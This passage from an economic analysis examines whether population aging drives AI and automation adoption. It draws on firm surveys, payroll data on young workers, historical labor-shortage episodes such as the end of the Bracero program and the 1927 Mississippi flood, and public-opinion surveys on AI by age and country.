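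Other results fit labor scarcity better. Firms in older countries were more likely to name an inadequately educated workforce as their biggest obstacle, by about 3.4 percentage points for every ten points of old-age dependency, though this could also reflect poor schools or mismatched skills. Aging had a larger effect on adoption in firms that spent more of their revenue on wages, where a labor shortage should hurt most.

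A shrinking workforce does not seem to be enough on its own to increase automation. In one test, Nguyen replaced the old-age dependency ratio with the growth of the working-age population. Slower growth was not associated with more automation, and the estimate had the wrong sign. Nguyen suggests that firms respond to aging that has built up over decades, not to the latest change in the number of workers. Another possible explanation comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, in which automation depends on the mix of older and middle-aged workers rather than the size of the workforce.

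### Which firms and countries respond to aging

The effect varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of firm. The table shows Nguyen's estimates by sector and size. The adoption rates by firm size are calculated from the totals in the study.

| | Adoption rate | Change for ten more points of old-age dependency | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.9% | +1.2 points | Significant |
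| Services | 1.1% | +0.3 points | Not significant |
| Small firms (under 20 employees) | 0.9% | +0.3 points | Marginal |
| Medium firms (20 to 99) | 2.2% | +0.5 points | Not significant |
| Large firms (100 or more) | 3.5% | +1.6 points | Highly significant |

Aging has a clear effect on automation in manufacturing. It makes sense that the effect is larger there, because factories contain many repetitive physical tasks that robots can do. At any given level of aging, service firms were more likely than manufacturers to use explicit AI. Nguyen describes this as a reversal of the sector pattern, but the study does not show that aging leads service firms to adopt AI, which is the claim that matters most for office work.

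The effect of aging is several times larger in large firms than in small ones, partly because a large firm can spread the cost of a robot, and of the engineers who set it up, over more output. The gap is much narrower relative to adoption rates, since the effect is a little under half of the rate for large firms and a third of the rate for small ones. When Nguyen weighted the firms to represent each country's businesses, most of which are small, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. The typical business in an older country may therefore be no more likely to automate than one in a younger country, even if large employers are.

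Asia is the fastest-aging region, and in October 2026 the IMF said that AI could help offset its shrinking workforce if adoption was even across the region and did not deepen existing disparities (AsiaOne, *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem*, 2026). If mostly large firms respond to aging, adoption is likely to be uneven within countries as well as between them, which would make those conditions harder to meet.

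The estimates by income group are the most awkward for the argument about aging and AI, which is mainly about rich countries. In middle-income countries, ten more points of old-age dependency are associated with 0.7 points more adoption, and the evidence is strong. In low-income countries the figure is 0.9 points and marginally significant. In the 27 advanced economies it is again about 0.7 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of 2.8.

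Part of the reason is that most advanced economies are already old, with ratios close to 30, so there are few young ones to compare them with. Nguyen also suggests that in countries with plenty of capital and long experience of automation, competition and company strategy matter more than the age of the population. The data can't show whether the effect has faded or is just hard to measure.

Nguyen repeated the main analysis without the high-income OECD group, got almost the same result, and took this to mean that the richest and oldest countries do not fully explain it. But this removed only the United States and Canada, so the three countries with the highest adoption rates, Denmark, Switzerland and Belgium, stayed in the sample.

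### Projecting the effect to 2060

The size of the effect is easiest to judge by applying it to a forecast. The OECD expects the average old-age dependency ratio of its members to reach 52 in 2060, from 31 in 2023. At 0.06 points of adoption for each point of aging, the rise of 21 implies

21 × 0.06 = 1.26, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Over 37 years, aging would raise the share of firms reporting AI or automation from 1.9% to 3.2%, or to 3.8% using the larger instrumental-variable estimate.

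This calculation is weak for several reasons. It uses differences between countries at one time to predict what will happen within a country over decades. It also goes well beyond the data, since Germany, one of the oldest countries in the sample, had a ratio of 36.7. It applies a worldwide average to rich countries, where the estimate is least precise. The definitions also differ slightly, because the OECD counts working age from 20 and Nguyen from 15.

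The 1.9% base is the least stable part, because it comes from interviews between 2022 and 2025, before AI agents could finish a day's work on their own. If half of all firms come to use agents, the 1.3-point effect would be a poor guide, since it was estimated when almost none did. Aging might matter more, because many more tasks would be near the point where a machine costs the same as a worker, or it might matter less, because AI would be the cheaper option in young countries too.

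Nguyen makes a similar projection for the world, where the old-age dependency ratio should rise by about 10 points between 2025 and 2050. Nguyen concludes that aging could sustain a long expansion in AI adoption even if the technology got no cheaper. The estimates support a lasting but slow increase in adoption, of 0.6 points in 25 years.

### Japan's late start with generative AI

Japan was slow to take up generative AI, though it should be the clearest case of aging leading to AI adoption. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put individual use at 26.7% in its 2025 white paper and 58.8% in the 2026 edition. Even after that increase, Japan was behind the United States, Germany and China, which all have younger populations.

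Aging can't explain a 32-point rise between one white paper and the next. Japan's old-age dependency ratio has risen by less than one point a year on average since 1980. At Nguyen's rate, a year of such aging would increase adoption among firms by about 0.05 points. The white papers count people who use a chatbot, while Nguyen counts firms that automate a process, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter much. Most of the rise must come from something that changed quickly, most likely more capable models, cheaper or free access, and employers who began to allow or encourage AI use.

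Falling costs and better models can explain why AI use rose, but not why Japan remained behind the other three countries, because they reach every country with access to them at about the same time. The cause of Japan's lag must be something that differs between countries, such as how companies are run, how well the models handle the language, or how people feel about AI. Economists who briefed Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve in November 2026 took a similar view of adoption and described the use of AI as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

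Management and access to capital also appear to matter. In Nguyen's data, firms with at least 10% foreign ownership were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to adopt AI or automation than similar firms without it. That is almost as large as the effect of a ten-point rise in old-age dependency, which took Japan roughly a decade. Foreign owners bring money and experience with new technology, and neither depends on the age of the local population.

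Japan, the oldest large economy, was not the first to embrace AI, but four countries are too few to show that aging slows AI. An older population can also lower the share of people who use chatbots while companies automate the jobs they can't fill, and the Japanese figures don't measure that automation. Japan has automated its factories without leading in generative AI, and its robot density is more than twice the world average.

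### Whether AI can do the missing workers' jobs

Faster adoption would relieve a labor shortage only if AI did the work that retirees leave behind, and a study from the Bank for International Settlements suggests that it often does not. Rees's *Old workers, young machines* (2026) finds that AI and robots most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health care have older workers and employ many people, but offer less scope for automation.

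André and Schief reach a similar conclusion about individuals in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, the OECD paper that found exposure to automation falling with age. They suggest that experience tends to complement AI, so it helps older workers with tasks for which it might replace younger ones. Total exposure, which combines automation and help with existing work, was highest in the middle of working life. This pattern was weaker among workers with the same education and occupation, so part of it comes from the jobs people hold.

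These findings make the relation between aging and AI less direct. If a hospital nurse retires just as a bank decides an AI agent can do a junior analyst's work, the country still has enough workers, but the hospital is short of staff until someone who might have become an analyst trains as a nurse. André and Schief expect AI to require movement between jobs, retraining and new businesses, and warn that all three may be weaker in aging societies. AI could then spread quickly through an aging country's offices without helping its hospitals and farms much.

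Robots are a partial exception. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots mainly replace production workers, who are disproportionately middle-aged or younger, and that robot adoption responded most to aging in industries that relied on these workers. In those industries, robots took over tasks for which aging had made workers scarce. Whether physical AI can do the same in nursing or farm work depends on how well it handles patients and fields, which are far less predictable than a welding line.

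AI could also ease shortages by keeping people in work for longer. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* reports that many older workers are well placed to gain from AI if they can acquire the skills. Jobs in which AI assists people often have flexible hours and can be done from home, which suits older workers and may encourage them to retire later. Later retirement leaves fewer posts to fill, so this kind of AI would reduce the scarcity that is supposed to drive further automation. However, *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) cites earlier research showing that older people recover less easily from job loss than younger people and that past automation hurt them more.

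### Young workers' jobs in the United States and Canada

If AI mainly replaces younger workers, the effect should appear first among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for it in the records of ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

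They found that total employment in these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

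The employment gap for young workers arose mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because of layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they mostly use it to improve their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, distinguishes codified knowledge, which a student can learn from books, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment fell for young people in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and rose for experienced workers in those that depend on tacit knowledge.

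Brynjolfsson and his co-authors stress that their findings are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the change. The gap remained when they excluded technology companies and controlled for rising interest rates and remote work. It shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. It was also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. Aging societies expect serious shortages in two of those sectors, so the payroll data are least reliable for some of the work most relevant to aging. Other researchers have nonetheless found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

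Statistics Canada, however, found little sign that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a Head Topics article on the same study (November 2026). That would suggest a weak job market for young people in general. In the American payroll data, by contrast, less exposed young workers gained jobs. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, also considers mass job losses unlikely and forecasts gradual change, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026).

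Even if AI did cause the American gap, a shortage of young workers probably did not cause firms to adopt AI. We would expect companies that couldn't find enough junior staff to offer them higher pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted but base pay hardly did, at a time when reports described a worsening market for entry-level workers. American firms seem to have wanted fewer beginners because AI could do some of their work, much like the firm in the earlier example that buys a robot at $1.60 a unit whether or not anyone retires.

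The same habit could later make labor scarcer in an aging country. People acquire tacit knowledge in junior jobs, and AI has so far been unable to replace that knowledge. A company that stops hiring 23-year-old programmers in 2026 will have fewer 40-year-old ones to choose from in 2043, when many of its current experts will have retired. Unless AI can do the experts' work by then, the company will have helped create its own labor shortage.

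## Natural experiments in which labor suddenly became scarce

Comparisons between countries leave some doubt about whether aging itself causes automation, because older countries also differ from younger ones in their schools and companies. A natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor for some places or people but not others, reduces this doubt. If a government suddenly bars a third of the farm workers in one state and none in another, schools and managers in both states stay the same, so a later difference in wages or machines probably comes from the loss of workers.

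Researchers usually compare changes in places that lost workers with changes in places that didn't, rather than comparing levels. If farm wages rose by 10 cents an hour both in a state that lost workers and in one that kept them, the estimated effect of scarcity is zero. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that wages in the two states would have changed by the same amount if neither had lost workers.

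### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American farms to hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. Almost half a million came each year at the bracero program's height in the 1950s. John F. Kennedy's administration argued that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, and in 1962 it sharply raised the wage growers had to offer braceros. Lyndon Johnson's administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

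In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used government archives to work out how much each state had depended on braceros. In Arizona, Arkansas, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, and about a third on average later in the decade. A second group of states relied on them for 3% to 4% of seasonal labor on average, and another group had none.

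Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, followed similar paths in the first two groups before and after the program ended. They rose faster in the states that had never employed braceros, the opposite of what Kennedy's argument implied. The number of American seasonal workers did not rise in response to the program's end. Clemens and colleagues calculate that losing 30% of a state's workers should have raised wages by about 12% if growers had kept the same equipment and crops, and by about 3% if they could buy more equipment but not change their methods or crops. Their estimates of the actual effect on wages rule out increases of either size.

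Officials at the time thought the policy had worked because they had no comparison group. Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz pointed out that farm wages rose across the country in 1965. But wages in California, which had used many braceros, rose at almost the same rate as the national average.

Few braceros seem to have stayed on illegally. Mexico recorded 179,298 leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returning, and the number of Mexicans caught by the US Border Patrol hardly rose in the next few years. These counts also show that the program had shrunk by more than half before it ended, so the loss of workers was less sudden than the end date suggests. Clemens and colleagues got much the same results when they treated 1962 as the start of the exclusion.

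Other economists are less sure that wages did not move. Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argues that problems with the data make the study unlikely to detect an effect reliably, and calls its conclusion "tentative at best." Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, reproduced the main results and found no compelling reason to reject them, but noted that the margins of error are too wide to establish that the effect was exactly zero. The original study is therefore stronger evidence that wages did not rise much than that they did not rise at all.

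Some workers did win large raises. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), an advocacy group, reports that the United Farm Workers union raised the pay of table grape harvesters from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour in 1966. A 40% raise in one crop may not change a state's average wage much. Because the raise came through a union, it is also hard to tell how much scarcity alone would have raised pay.

### Machines instead of higher pay

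Tomatoes grown for canning and sauce are the clearest example of how growers coped. In 1950, two researchers at the University of California, Davis, began developing a harvesting machine and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. The expected end of the Bracero program spurred this work, according to the agricultural magazine Choices (2012). The machine roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers bought one while they could still hire braceros. The California figures below come from The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* and de la Peña (2013).

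| | Harvesting machines | Share of crop picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | About 60 | 1% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | More than 1,450 | 95% |

The end of the program hardly affected Ohio, which also grew tomatoes, and Clemens and colleagues found no similar jump in machine harvesting there.

In the earlier robot example, a shortage could still raise wages until the machine became cheaper. The Bracero model shows how wages might not rise at all. Where a machine was available, growers responded to scarcity by using more machines rather than raising pay. Suppose 90 workers harvest 1,000 acres of tomatoes. They pick 800 acres by hand, with ten workers per 100 acres, and 200 acres by machine, with five workers per 100 acres. Both methods cost growers the same, so growers use both. If 30 workers leave, the other 60 can still harvest the whole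 crop once growers switch 600 acres to machines. Each hand-picked acre has as many workers as before, and no grower has a reason to offer them more. Wages would start to rise only if fewer than 50 workers were left, because all the land would already be harvested by machine.

The evidence for other mechanized crops supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Machines were already picking 78% of the main type of American cotton by 1964, and the sugar beet data cover only one year after the program ended.

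Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues found that in the states that had relied on braceros, output of all five crops fell sharply relative to other states and stayed lower. Wages were still held down, because a grower who can't make money from asparagus at a higher wage can plant something else or leave the field empty.

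Businesses outside farming also cut production when they can't get workers. The United States limits visas for low-skill jobs outside agriculture and uses a lottery to decide which firms can apply for them. Marginal Revolution's *The effect of low-skilled immigration on domestic labor* (2022) quotes Clemens and Lewis's study of the 2021 lottery. Firms that could employ 10% more foreign workers because of the lottery raised production by about 1.6% and did not employ fewer Americans. The lottery is better evidence of cause than the Bracero program because it assigned the shortages to firms at random. However, one year gives the firms that lost little time to reorganize their work around machines.

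The tomato harvester eventually cost as much as $200,000, and de la Peña describes how it pushed out small growers and moved production to the flat, irrigated land around Fresno. Brandt and French (1983) estimated that larger harvests created enough work in canneries and elsewhere to offset much, but not all, of the loss of picking jobs. The new jobs tended to need more skill and pay better. In the long run, consumers gained the most, through lower prices.

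Labor scarcity did not prevent resistance to mechanization. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, published in Choices, reports that opponents sued the University of California in 1979 for spending public money on a harvester that, they said, put people out of work and benefited only large producers. By then the harvester had been in use for well over a decade, so the suit came too late to slow its adoption.

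### Inventions after the program ended

Tomato growers bought a machine that already existed. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the shortage also led to new inventions. He compared 16 crops for which foreign workers had supplied between 2% (tobacco) and 55% (lettuce) of seasonal labor in 1964. He used a computer search of patent texts to match these crops with 2,563 American harvesting and mowing inventions from 1948 to 1985.

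Patents rose most for the crops that lost the most workers. A crop whose share of foreign workers had been 16 percentage points higher gained about 71% more patents, or nearly three extra a year for an average crop. The effect peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least 15. San suspects that some of the first inventions were almost ready when the program ended, and that the shortage prompted inventors to finish them.

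The type of invention also fits the theory of directed technological change. Harvesting took up about half of all labor on these crops, and patents for harvesting technology responded strongly. Patents for soil preparation technology, a task that took about 15% of labor, did not respond measurably.

Sixteen crops is a small sample, though San got similar results when he predicted each crop's use of braceros from its distance to Mexico. A patent also doesn't guarantee a working machine. Lettuce had depended on foreign workers more than any other crop, and its output still fell in the states that lost them.

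The new technology also did not make up for growers' losses. In the states that had used braceros, farmland in the counties most exposed to the end of the program lost value relative to farmland in other counties, and had not recovered by 1982. Growers had fought to keep the program, and the land values suggest they were right that it benefited them. Together with the wage results, this means that ending the program probably hurt landowners without doing much for the workers it was supposed to help.

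### The Mississippi flood of 1927

A shortage of workers can also take decades to have its full effect. In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black families left the flooded counties for good, partly because of how white landowners had treated them in the refugee camps. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to similar counties that stayed dry, and the gap persisted.

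Landowners in the flooded counties then bought more equipment. By 1930 they had only replaced what the flood destroyed, but by 1940 they had substantially more than their neighbors, and the gap kept growing. The estimated gap in tractors per farm was 0.04 in 1940, 0.17 in 1954 and 0.62 in 1970. The slow start suggests that the extra machinery did not just replace what was lost. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no such change. The later figures are less reliable, however, because a gap in 1970 could have many causes other than a flood 43 years earlier.

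The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white residents largely replaced the Black families who had left. The flood therefore made low-paid workers scarce rather than workers in general. Hornbeck and Naidu had no county wage data but found that crop value per resident rose, which is consistent with higher labor costs.

Landowners did not welcome this modernization. They needed Black workers badly enough to offer them protection from white violence, but they also used threats and force to stop them from leaving. In the refugee camps, landowners could apply to have "their" workers sent back, and guards whipped people who tried to escape. Workers gain leverage from an employer's dependence on them only if they are free to withhold their work or leave.

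### Emigration from Sweden and immigration to Germany

In Sweden, labor scarcity appears to have brought workers higher pay and more political influence. About a century before the Bracero program ended, severe frosts ruined harvests and started a wave of emigration to the United States. *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) uses the fact that frost led more people to leave if they lived near a port. Frost alone might affect later farming, and a port alone might attract industry, so the paper uses only the combination of the two to estimate the effects of emigration.

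A study of emigration from Sweden found that places with more emigration later produced more patents and used more capital relative to labor, in both farming and industry. According to the technology policy institute ITIF (2020), an earlier version of the study estimated that 10% more emigration before 1900 led to 6% more patents between 1900 and 1914. Another early version, Karadja and Prawitz's *Mass Migration, Cheap Labor, and Innovation*, also found higher wages for unskilled farm workers. This wage finding differs from the Bracero result, perhaps because Swedish farmers had no ready substitute for workers like the tomato harvester.

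The political effects are even more relevant to human disempowerment. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2019) used the same method and found that emigration increased labor movement membership, strike participation, voting, and local welfare spending. Labor-saving technology and workers' influence grew in the same places, so such technology does not always reduce workers' leverage, at least while employers still need many workers.

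An aging society may not get the same benefit. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that Swedes organized more because friends and relatives in America could help them find jobs there, which gave them more bargaining power with employers at home. A colleague's retirement doesn't give the remaining workers a contact abroad. They may still find it easier to get a job with another local employer, but only if that employer has not automated the same work.

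Germany offers a test of the reverse case, in which labor became more plentiful. In the 1990s and 2000s, the government assigned ethnic German immigrants, mostly from the former Soviet Union, to particular regions. *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) found that regions produced fewer automation patents when they received more of these workers. The effect was strongest after about two years and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers. This supports the link between scarcity and automation in a modern industrial economy, and it suggests that a country that offsets aging with immigration may invent less automation technology.

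### Subsidized robots in Japanese nursing homes

Unlike the experiments so far, in which the number of workers changed, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studies a change in the cost of robots in Japanese nursing homes, where workers were already scarce. Its results therefore show how automation affects workers in an industry that is short of them, but can't show whether scarcity leads to automation.

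Eggleston and her colleagues estimated how robots affect nursing home staffing by using subsidies for care robots, which differed between prefectures, Japan's regional governments. Two similar homes could therefore face different prices for the same robot. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. A home might buy robots because it is well run, which would also help it keep staff, or because its staff keep quitting. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, differences in staffing between prefectures with larger and smaller subsidies show the effect of the robots. The method would fail if, for example, prefectures with the worst shortages offered both larger subsidies and other help with recruitment.

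Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people. The increase came from care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and the homes also had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the researchers think is consistent with a lighter burden of care. A nurse who works fewer night shifts may earn less each month without a cut in her hourly rate, so the lower pay is not clear evidence that robots weakened nurses' bargaining position.

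These robots mostly helped staff monitor and move residents, and did not replace staff. They eased the shortage by making the job easier to stay in, whereas the tomato harvester eased one by reducing the number of pickers growers needed. A robot that could care for a resident without help might instead reduce the number of staff needed.

### Applying these results to aging and AI

Aging shrinks the workforce much more slowly than any of these shocks did. The states that relied most on braceros lost about a third of their seasonal farm workers within roughly a decade, while the OECD projects that its working-age population will fall by 8% over 37 years. Slow change gives companies more time to develop machines, and the tomato harvester shows that engineers can start long before the workers are gone. But it also gives governments time to admit migrants or raise the retirement age, and companies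 time to move abroad. The natural experiments may therefore overstate how much automation a year of aging causes, even if aging does increase automation.

Retirement also affects demand differently than the braceros' departure did. Braceros lived in isolated camps and spent little of their pay in the United States, so demand fell little when they left. Retired people keep buying things, and they need more care as they get older. Asparagus growers could respond to a labor shortage by growing less, but if nursing homes cut back, older people go without care or their families have to provide it. That gives a government more reason to subsidize machines than Congress had in 1965.

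Almost all the work in these studies was manual, and farming may be a special case. San notes that new farm technology tends to save more labor than new technology in other industries, so labor scarcity may encourage less invention elsewhere. Each machine also did only a few tasks. A tomato picker replaced by a harvester could look for a job in a cannery, where the harvester couldn't do the work, but an office worker replaced by an AI agent may find that the same agent can do most of the other office jobs available.

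San argues that if a shortage of workers encourages companies to invent labor-saving machines, then AI that frees up large numbers of workers should discourage further automation by making labor cheap again. This effect would depend on people accepting lower wages, and it would be small if AI's costs fell faster than their pay.

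## Surveys of how older people and aging societies view AI

Larry Fink's prediction that machines will replace people more easily in shrinking countries is partly a claim about public opinion. It could be true in two ways. Older people might mind AI less than younger people, so a society would become more accepting as it ages. Or people of every age might be more accepting in countries with old populations, perhaps because they know that nurses are hard to find. These explanations are easy to confuse, but the survey evidence for each is different.

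### Older people are usually more worried

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and a median of 16% were more excited.

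In 19 of the 25 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned. (The summary of the results gives 18, but the chart lists 19.) The table shows the share of each age group that was mainly concerned in seven of these countries.

| | All adults | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–49 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 34% | 41% | 58% |
| United States | 50% | 47% | 48% | 54% |
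| Brazil | 48% | 32% | 52% | 60% |
| Greece | 47% | 18% | 45% | 59% |
| Germany | 29% | 20% | 23% | 35% |
| Japan | 28% | 14% | 16% | 38% |
| Israel | 21% | 14% | 20% | 29% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups ranged from 41 percentage points in Greece to 7 in the United States. The six countries with no significant gap were South Korea, India, Indonesia, Turkey, Kenya and Nigeria. Older people were not significantly less concerned than younger people in any of the 25 countries.

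In many countries older people were also more likely to give no answer. This can't explain the gap in concern, because people who did not answer still count toward their age group's total. Counting them makes older people look less concerned than they would if everyone had answered.

Age may matter less than familiarity. In Greece, 68% of people under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those who were online less often. That difference is nearly as large as the gap in concern between age groups, and the two overlap because young people spend more time online. If unfamiliarity is the main reason older Greeks worry, their concern could fade as they get used to AI. But familiarity doesn't always reassure people, as the recent experience of young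 Americans shows.

### Young Americans are catching up

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* (2026) gives the share who were mainly concerned each year:

| | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
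| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Concern about AI rose among Americans of every age between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Since then it has stayed about level among people over 65 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64, who are now the least concerned, but it has kept rising among people under 30. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 points in 2026, and a 4-point gap is too small to be statistically meaningful in a survey of this size.

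Concern about jobs is a likely reason. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. Among people over 65, it rose from 58% to 63%. The young may be responding to the weak market for junior staff that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, or to news coverage of it.

Young Americans are the most negative age group about AI's long-term effect on society. In a February survey for *Americans and AI 2026*, published in June, Pew Research Center asked what effect AI would have on society over 20 years. Among people under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those over 65. The young were also more likely to expect AI to harm them personally, by 37% to 28%.

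Part of this difference comes from uncertainty. In the oldest group, 21% were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% in the youngest. The gap shrinks from 13 points to 8 when unsure respondents are excluded, with 52% of people under 30 and 44% of people over 65 expecting a negative effect. Many older Americans seem uneasy about AI without having decided that it will do harm. Between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

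These figures also allow a rough estimate of how aging itself changes national opinion. Suppose that out of every 100 American adults, ten moved from the youngest group to the oldest, and each group kept its June 2026 views. National concern would rise by

0.10 × (59 − 55) = 0.4 percentage points.

The actual rise between 2021 and 2026 was 15 points, even though the age structure hardly changed in that time. In Greece, where the age gap is ten times as wide, the same shift would add about 4 points. In both countries, aging would make the public slightly more concerned about AI.

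Even this small effect depends on people taking on the views of older people as they age. If each generation instead keeps its views, today's 25-year-olds may remain more worried than today's 55-year-olds as both groups age. Five years of surveys are too few to tell which is happening.

### Older countries are not consistently more accepting

South Korea and the United States have almost the same old-age dependency ratio, but only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Among the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues compared, South Korea's share was the lowest, and the United States tied with Italy for the highest. Italy is one of the world's oldest countries, but the share was only 28% in Japan and 29% in Germany, which are also much older than South Korea. Among younger countries, the share was low in India (19%) and Nigeria (24%) but nearly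 half in Brazil.

The speed of aging doesn't explain the differences well either. South Korea is aging faster than almost any other country, so its people might welcome machines because they expect a worker shortage. But people in India and Indonesia are also enthusiastic, and those countries won't face such a shortage for decades.

Ipsos (2026), a market research company, found a similar spread in the Asia-Pacific region. It measured excitement and nervousness separately:

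| | Excited about AI | Nervous about AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% |

People in China (83%), Indonesia (76%) and South Korea (74%) were also highly excited about AI, but not as nervous as people in India or Thailand. Ipsos describes Japan as fitting neither the enthusiastic countries nor the nervous ones. Japan therefore differs from South Korea and China, the neighbors whose demographic future most resembles its own.

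People could agree with both statements, so the two columns can add up to more than 100%. At least 42% of Indians must have been both excited and nervous. This overlap also explains how 74% of South Koreans can be excited in the Ipsos data when only 22% were mainly excited in Pew's, since another 61% told Pew they were equally excited and concerned. The share of people in a country who are "excited" can therefore include many who also have doubts.

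### Why older people and older countries can point in opposite directions

A country with an older population can have less concern about AI than a country with a younger one, even if older people in every country are more concerned than younger people. Suppose half the adults in Country A are 50 or over, compared with only a quarter in Country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 50 and over | 50% | 25% |
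| Concerned, among those 50 and over | 40% | 60% |
| Concerned, among those under 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Concerned, among all adults | 30% | 45% |

The last row is an average of the two age groups, weighted by their size:

A: 0.50 × 40 + 0.50 × 20 = 30

B: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45

Overall concern is lower in Country A because its people are 20 points less worried than people of the same age in Country B. The last row therefore doesn't show that aging makes people accept AI. If Country A keeps aging until 70% of its adults are 50 or over, and each age group keeps its views, concern there rises from 30% to 34%.

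Japan is far older than Brazil, and in both countries people over 50 are the most concerned about AI. Yet only 28% of Japanese adults were mainly concerned, compared with 48% of Brazilians, because each age group in Japan was less concerned than the same group in Brazil. Differences in age structure cannot explain this gap. Even if all Brazilian adults were under 35 and answered as young Brazilians do now, 32% would be mainly concerned, which is still more than in Japan.

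The comparison doesn't rule out that living in an aging country could make people, including the young, more willing to accept machines, just as Engbom found that Swedes started fewer firms when those around them were older. Japan's figures fit this idea, but Italy's and Greece's don't, unless something else there outweighs the effect. Japan and Brazil also differ in language, income, recent growth and trust in government, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters.

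### Japanese pessimism about AI

The Japanese show little concern about AI, but they aren't hopeful about it either. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's March 2026 article *AI Pessimism in Japan* looks at 2024 Ipsos data from 32 countries. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society. Their answers were closer to those in several Western countries than to the optimistic ones in the rest of Asia, although they had become slightly more positive since 2022. Together with Pew's figures, these results suggest that the Japanese expect little from AI rather than fear it.

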